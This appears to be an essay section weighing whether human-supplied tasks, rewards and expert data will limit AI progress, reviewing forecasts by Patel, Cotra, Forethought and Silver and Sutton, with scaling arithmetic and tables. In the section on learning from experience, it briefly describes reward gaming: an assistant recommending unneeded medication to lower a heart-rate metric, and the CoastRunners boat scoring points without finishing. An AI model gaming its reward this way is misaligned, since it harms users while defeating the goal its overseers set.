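Even a developer who could pay for OmegaStar's computation might have to wait years for people to supply the tasks, rewards and judgements. The argument that human input will set the pace of progress in this way has four premises:

1. Broadly capable agents must train on a very large number of distinct tasks.
2. Each task needs human input of its own.
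3. The supply of that input grows more slowly than computation.
4. AI systems cannot supply it themselves at sufficient quality.

The conclusion requires all four premises to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, the conclusion would have a 41 per cent chance. Its chance would actually be somewhere between 41 and 80 per cent, because the premises tend to be true or false together. If researchers found a way to train an agent that learns a new job as quickly as a person does, for example, it would need both fewer training tasks and less human help with each.

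### Expert data for every skill

In *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay for his Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel (2026) argues that agents have improved mainly because developers gave them more and better data for each skill. He doubts that training has become much more sample-efficient in recent years. He sees reinforcement learning as largely another way of producing data. Because it works only if some attempts succeed, he argues, people first have to provide expert examples in every field.

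Patel finds indirect support in how fast competitors catch up. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the field, reported that open models trail the best closed ones by only four months. Patel argues that data must be driving most of the progress, because competitors can train on a closed model's answers but can't collect its training tricks in the same way. I think this is weak evidence, because researchers also publish their methods and change employers, and we would also expect a short lag if the tricks spread quickly.

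Patel supports the claim that each skill needs so much data by comparing models with people. Someone who hears or reads about 2,000 words an hour takes in roughly 200 million by adulthood. The largest models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. At 10 trillion, that is 50,000 tokens for each word the person took in, and at 100 trillion it is 500,000. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours. Patel thinks that even if the teenager's sixteen earlier years of experience with the physical world are counted, the total is at most a thousandth of the data that Waymo and Tesla needed for their self-driving cars.

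Patel argues that evolution did not do the pre-training for people, because the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, too little to store as much learned knowledge as a leading model's terabytes of parameters. The genome could still specify a very good way of learning. People also take in a great deal through their eyes and ears, but blind and deaf people reach the same general intelligence with much less.

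A fair comparison with human drivers would let the machine learn about the world before it learns to drive, as people do. In the discussion of *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, one participant described a test in which a system could first spend time in virtual worlds, watch YouTube videos and read books, then get 30 hours in real cars with minimal instruction. The participant argued that no general learning algorithm can yet learn to drive this way, because otherwise a company would have used one instead of doing the much harder work that Waymo and Tesla did. Given the money at stake, the fact that no company has done so is fairly good evidence for this claim.

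### Would a larger model need less data?

Larger models learn more from the same data. By Patel's rough figures, the brain has 100 trillion connections and a leading model has 5 trillion parameters. To test whether further growth could make models as data-efficient as the brain, he asks how much data an infinitely large model would save.

He uses the results of Chinchilla, a 2022 DeepMind study of how to divide a training budget between model size and data. It fitted the loss formula introduced earlier, in which the loss is an irreducible $E$ plus a parameter term $A/N^{\alpha}$ and a data term $B/D^{\beta}$, with $\alpha$ at about 0.34 and $\beta$ at about 0.28. Training cost is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. If a developer has divided the budget in the best way, moving a little of it from parameters to data changes nothing, which requires

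$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

The loss above $E$ is then $(1+\beta/\alpha)$ times the data term. An infinitely large model has no parameter term, so it can reach the same loss with a data term that much larger. If it needs $D'$ tokens,

$$\frac{D}{D'} = \left(1+\frac{\beta}{\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta} \approx 8.5.$$

So Patel's figure of about 10 is right. He adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, which is true only in that the saving is always finite. The factor would be about 7 if both exponents were 0.35, but 1,024 if both were 0.1. With the Chinchilla values, an infinitely large model would reduce a gap of 50,000 to about 6,000.

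The calculation holds for one training method. Kim and colleagues got the equivalent of about five times as much text by changing the method, and the formula sets no limit on what a better one could achieve. The formula also describes how well a model predicts text on average. It doesn't give the number of accounting tasks a model needs once it has been trained on most of what people have written about accounting.

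### When inefficient training is still worth it

Patel concedes that developers don't need human-level sample efficiency to automate a lot of office work. A person who had to read every public program on GitHub to become a competent programmer would never be worth training, but a developer can train a model this way and spread the cost over billions of sessions. The higher estimate for the cost of tasks in the earlier section was \$100 million per occupation, or 10 cents per session over a billion sessions.

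Agents could therefore need many tasks, each requiring human work, and human input could still be an expense that developers willingly pay. Paying for it works best for common tasks, which developers can anticipate. Patel thinks many jobs, including software engineering, regularly involve problems far from anything in the training data. He would bet that demand for human software engineers will be higher in 2028 than in 2026. The outcome would be weak evidence about training, since demand could rise just for the reason he gives, which is that AI makes each engineer more productive.

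### The length of the feedback loop

A task that takes a year might also need a year of experience before anyone knows whether the agent did it well. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, made this delay a central part of a forecast for transformative AI, which she defined roughly as AI that would make the economy grow ten times faster. Her formula for the computation needed to train such a system is

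$$C = F \times h \times kP^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the computation the model uses per second of experience at human speed, and $P$ is its number of parameters. Training requires $kP^{\alpha}$ rounds of useful feedback, and each round takes $h$ seconds of experience. Cotra calls $h$ the effective horizon length. It is under a second for balancing a pole on one's hand and could be months or years for running a company.

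As an example, she estimates the cost of training a model that can learn a new video game as quickly as a person. She assumes an hour of experience per round, $10^{11}$ FLOP per second and about 3 billion parameters. With $k=1{,}700$ and $\alpha=0.8$, the total is

$$10^{11}\times 3{,}600\times 1{,}700\times(3\times10^{9})^{0.8}\approx 2\times10^{25}\text{ FLOP},$$

or about \$200 million at the price she used. If useful feedback came every second instead of every hour, the same training would cost about \$60,000.

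For transformative AI, she used about $10^{16}$ FLOP per second and $3\times10^{14}$ parameters. The formula then gives nearly $10^{31}$ FLOP with feedback every second and about $2\times10^{38}$ with feedback every year. Her median estimates ranged from $10^{31}$ to $10^{38}$, so the length of the feedback loop accounted for nearly the whole range. On the same assumptions, OmegaStar's $10^{34}$ FLOP would be enough to train with feedback about every 25 minutes.

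Human input can shorten the feedback loop. Cotra compares this to parents who show approval when a child brushes their teeth, so that the child doesn't have to wait years to learn from cavities. Demonstrations also shorten the loop, since an agent can copy an expert's next action without waiting for its eventual result. Cotra notes that a little human feedback could help a lot if predicting people's approval takes a much smaller network than doing the task. A developer can therefore pay people to judge the agent's steps, or use more computation to learn from the eventual results.

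The loop may also be shorter than it looks, because an agent can learn most parts of a long task from quick feedback. Suppose an agent learns to move its limbs from feedback at every step, but only finds out after 10,000 steps whether it walked in the right direction. If choosing the direction is a thousandth of what it has to learn, the average horizon is about 11 steps.

Experiments support the general form of Cotra's model more than any particular forecast from it. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* found that the computation needed for reinforcement learning follows a power law in model size, with a multiplier that varies a lot between environments. An Epoch AI researcher concluded in *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis*, with low confidence, that forecasters can't use the hypothesis in practice to estimate how much computation training will take. Horizon length is hard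 to measure, and developers can do most of the training on short tasks before moving to longer ones. Language models already learn this way, since pre-training gives them feedback on every token.

### How Cotra's forecast changed

Cotra's first forecast centred on the 2050s, and by 2022 she had moved her median to about 2040. She had expected that a transformative system would have to learn unfamiliar skills as efficiently as a person, which could require training with long feedback loops. She came to think that the first such systems might only need to automate AI research, and could learn much of that from existing code and short tasks. They could then find better learning methods. On this view, an agent can start with a much narrower range of training tasks, as long as they cover AI research well.

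*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's model, finds that the length of the feedback loop mattered less than the speed of algorithmic progress. Each year, training computation grew about 3.6 times, by Epoch AI's figures, and better algorithms made each unit of computation about 3 times as effective. She had expected algorithms to improve by about 30 per cent a year. When the forecaster John Crox put the newer figures into an updated version of her model, it predicted human-level AI in 2030.

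Forethought suggests that much of the measured algorithmic progress may be due to better data, which would weaken this apparent evidence against a human-input bottleneck. If a developer replaces poor examples with expert ones, a model can reach the same ability with less computation even though the algorithm hasn't changed. Some of the threefold yearly improvement may therefore have come from human work. If so, a forecaster who extends the trend is assuming that data will keep improving at the same rate.

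Forecasts based directly on what agents can do have the same problem. METR, which tests AI agents, measures the length of tasks that an agent can complete half the time, based on how long they take a human expert. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that has used these measurements to estimate when an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding agents. Human data contributed to the performance METR measured, so extending the trend assumes that human data will keep contributing.

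Cotra, who now works at METR, has since found her forecasts too cautious again. In January 2026 she expected agents to reach tasks of about 24 hours by the end of the year. In February, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she raised her guess for December to over 100 hours and gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would fully automate AI research during 2026.

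Cotra also suggests that a long task may really be many shorter ones. A school test with a hundred questions is a hundred tasks of thirty seconds, and a large software project may be many tasks that each take a few weeks. If so, an agent that can reliably do 80-hour tasks could contribute to projects of any size, and people wouldn't need to build training tasks that last a year. She doubts that this will work completely, because dividing up a six-month project well might itself take two months.

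*Long form data bottlenecks might stall AI progress for years* argues the opposite. Someone who works on a project for months has to take account of old code, experimental results, error reports and changing goals. The essay estimates that an AI programmer would have to reason over at least a million tokens to do six months of such work, and good training examples of that length are scarce. Splitting the project among agents helps only if each agent can work without knowing most of the project's history.

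How easy a task is to check may matter more than how long it is. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that, when results are easy to verify, agents can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than METR's tests suggest. Its author had expected a factor of about 4. If the estimate is right, many agents can already handle long tasks that are easy to check, and the human input they lack is a good way of judging their work on tasks that are hard to check.

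### Expert labour and computation

No one seems to have published a series for expert labour that matches Epoch AI's figures for computation. The nearest substitute is the revenue of companies that sell it. Mercor's grew by 70 per cent in the year to mid-2026, compared with 260 per cent a year for training computation. If both rates continued, the gap would widen quickly:

| After | Training computation | Spending on experts | Computation per dollar of expert work |
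|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 3.6 times | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 3 years | 47 times | 4.9 times | 9.5 times |
| 5 years | 605 times | 14 times | 43 times |

The direction is probably right, but the sizes are uncertain. Mercor is one company, and some of its growth may come from higher pay or from customers who left its competitors. If pay per hour rose by 20 per cent, hours worked grew by only 42 per cent. Computation also grew partly because chips became cheaper, so spending on it rose more slowly than the growth shown in the table.

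Forethought cites reports that Mercor's revenue was running at roughly \$2 billion a year by mid-2026, and that its competitor Surge AI had revenue of about \$1 billion. Mercor's reported revenue for the first half of the year was \$600 million, or \$1.2 billion at an annual rate. Fast growth during those months might explain some of the difference. Forethought also warns that such revenues overstate how much expert work goes into the best models, because they include the companies' margins, less skilled work and sales to other customers.

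Slower growth matters only if training needs human input to keep pace. By the earlier estimate, Mercor's paid work is equivalent to 4,100 full-time experts, from a network of five million people. If that work grew 3.6-fold each year, it would occupy the whole network in about five and a half years. At Mercor's recent growth rate, it would take about thirteen years. A field with only 50 qualified judges could run short of them immediately at either rate.

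The work per task may be growing too. The length of software tasks that agents can do has been doubling a little less than twice a year. If the expert time per task rose in proportion, the same number of tasks would take nearly four times as many expert hours each year as the year before, and the supply of those hours seems to be growing more slowly than that. Splitting long tasks into short ones, or having models build and check the tasks, would avoid much of this increase.

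Expert labour is still affordable. At the roughly \$150 an hour that OpenAI reportedly paid former bankers, employing 100 people full time for a year would cost \$30 million. The evidence therefore supports the claim that expert labour grows more slowly, but it doesn't establish that it is scarce in most fields.

### When AI systems make the data

Forethought largely accepts the bottleneck argument for the period before AI systems match human researchers. It thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research, because there is plenty of code to learn from but few demonstrations of research taste, the judgement of which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing. How long the delay lasts depends on how well reinforcement learning generalises as developers scale it up.

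After that point, Forethought expects AI systems to do most of the work of improving AI software, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. In its account, the explosion starts when a company would make about as much progress with only its AI systems as with only its human researchers. The AI systems would be faster and more numerous than people but would still need far more data than people do to learn something new.

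This causes trouble when AI systems invent new methods. Today's models understand the Transformer, the network design behind most language models, from millions of tutorials, answers and programs that people wrote. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. Adding a few papers about it to the next model's training data won't help much, because the model needs many examples of an idea in different settings. Forethought calls the work of generating that material a paradigm tax.

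Better data also becomes harder to get. Filtering and expert examples can raise data quality only to the level of the best experts and the best things people have built. Beyond that, a model has to produce examples better than any it has seen, for instance by thinking for much longer about each one. Forethought expects this to work, since checking an answer is often easier than finding it, and experts already build tasks they couldn't solve themselves. But it expects this process to be slower.

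Forethought thinks progress would still accelerate because poor data would slow each step by about the same proportion. In its example, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and another month to reach superintelligence. If poor data makes both steps take 50 per cent longer, they take six months and six weeks, so the second is still much faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the total time.

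The argument depends on the handicap staying constant. If the first step took 1.5 times as long and the second took 6 times as long, both would take six months and the acceleration would disappear. That could happen if checking became much harder as the work moved further beyond what people understand. Forethought also describes the opposite possibility, that data is already getting harder to improve each year as it approaches expert level, so passing that level would remove an existing drag on progress.

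Some evidence is available now, because data in several fields is already close to expert level. Forethought thinks it plausible that progress in those fields hasn't slowed, which would suggest the effect is small. But it presents no measurements, and faster growth in computation could have hidden a slowdown.

A commenter on the essay doubted that acceleration could begin before AI learns as efficiently as people do, because research taste has to keep up with a changing field and a system that needs thousands of examples would always be behind. Forethought answers a similar objection by arguing that AI systems could compensate with constant testing and very long thinking, while people kept doing the parts of the work where data is scarce. This answer is plausible for the stage when AI matches human researchers and people are still involved, but less convincing for later stages, when human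 researchers can no longer follow the work.

### A thousand people for four months

The rest of the economy comes after AI research, and every job in it involves things that no model has seen. Forethought thinks AI could learn most of them quickly. For each job, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear video cameras, which would produce about 300 years of experience in four months.

The arithmetic works if these are working years. At 2,000 hours a year, 1,000 people work about 667,000 hours in four months, or 333 years of full-time work. Paying each person \$50 an hour would cost about \$33 million per occupation. Covering the 800 occupations that Foody counts would take 800,000 people and about \$27 billion.

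Whether 667,000 hours is enough depends on how much more experience the system needs than a person does. If a new employee takes two years, or 4,000 hours, to become competent, the recordings would be enough for a system that needs up to about 170 times as much experience. A system that needed 1,000 times as much would require recording 6,000 people for each job, and one that needed 10,000 times as much would require 60,000. That might be possible for nurses or accountants, but many specialised jobs have fewer than 60,000 workers.

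Four months is also too short for some jobs, however many people take part. It could miss an accountant's year-end or a farmer's harvest, and it wouldn't show how most long projects turn out. For skills specific to one role, Forethought accepts that AI would have to follow the person doing the job, as an apprentice would.

Forethought's argument therefore depends on AI finding a much more sample-efficient way to learn. Forethought suggests four routes: better training algorithms, learning during use without changing the model's parameters, training on data that AI generates from real examples, and an entirely new approach. It is unsure whether better algorithms would be enough, because it isn't clear how much more sample-efficient language model training has become. It expects some combination of the four to work, partly because the human brain is proof that efficient learning is possible.

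Forethought also expects a method developed on digital tasks to transfer to real jobs. AlphaZero's algorithm worked for several games, although each trained network played only one. The Transformer was designed for text but also works for images, sound and robot control. Developers could test a new method on very different kinds of software before using it elsewhere. These examples are good evidence that learning algorithms transfer, but they don't make it much more likely that AI will find the algorithm Forethought's argument depends on.

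Forethought estimates that models learn from five to six orders of magnitude more tokens than people do. Closing even a 50,000-fold gap would take about seven improvements as large as the fivefold one that Kim and colleagues measured. AI systems doing research much faster than people might manage that, and pre-trained models may already need less data for a new job than this comparison suggests. But the claim that data won't delay the wider economy assumes success on a problem that human researchers have worked on for decades.

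Companies may also refuse to hand over recordings that would help competitors. Forethought thinks an AI developer could pay most of them enough to agree, or train a separate system that only the company could use. In one of its examples, three companies that supply bread, butter and cheese earn \$1 each. If all three sell their data, the total rises to \$9. If only two sell, the total is \$5, but the holdout takes \$4 and the other two share \$1. All three would gain from a fair deal, but each can do better by agreeing last. Forethought isn't sure how realistic this is, and guesses that in competitive industries AI would learn most work within a year of the explosion.

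### Learning from experience instead

Silver and Sutton reach a similar conclusion about the future with a different argument. They think human data limits how capable agents can become. They argue that in mathematics, programming and science, developers have used up much of the best human data, which by definition doesn't contain new theorems or inventions. More of it would mostly help an agent approach what people already know.

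The proposal is to base the reward on measured results instead of a person's prediction of whether an action is good. A fitness assistant, for example, could learn from its user's heart rate, sleep and activity, with occasional feedback from the user about which of these matter. People can still contribute by reporting results, such as how a cake tastes, rather than predicting them from the recipe.

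AlphaProof, DeepMind's system for mathematical proofs, is one of their examples. It began with about 100,000 formal proofs that people had written, then generated about 100 million more by reinforcement learning with a program that checks proofs. People didn't have to write more proofs as the training grew.

Proofs are an unusually favourable case because a program can reject every invalid one. Measured results in ordinary life are easier to exploit. An assistant rewarded for a user's low resting heart rate might recommend medication the user doesn't need, much as the boat in CoastRunners collected points without finishing the race. Silver and Sutton expect user feedback to correct such problems, but that feedback brings back some of the human judgement they hoped to reduce.

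Real results can also take a long time. If a treatment takes a year to work, a thousand agents can observe a thousand cases at once, but none of them will know the result until the year is over. More computation can't shorten the wait unless the agents have a good simulation. Progress would then depend on how quickly real results arrive rather than on human input, so this objection challenges the optimistic view but doesn't support the argument that human input is the bottleneck.

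### Where the forecasters disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the forecasters are discussing different periods. Patel mainly describes current training, while Forethought mostly considers what happens after AI can do AI research. The forecasters generally haven't named tests that would change their minds, so the observations below follow from their arguments.

| Forecaster | Position on the premises | What would count against it |
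|---|---|---|
| Patel | Accepts that current agents need many tasks with expert data for each; leaves open whether AI researchers can remove the need | An agent learns an unfamiliar job from a few weeks of ordinary practice |
| Cotra | Doubts that the first transformative systems need a very wide range of tasks, or that long projects need equally long training tasks | Agents reliably do 80-hour tasks but still can't combine them into projects lasting months |
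| Forethought | Rejects the claim that AI can't supply good enough data once it matches human researchers | Each advance beyond expert-level data takes longer than the one before |
| Silver and Sutton | Reject the claim that each task needs its own human input, because agents can learn from results | Agents with plentiful real-world experience stop improving until people add more examples or ratings |
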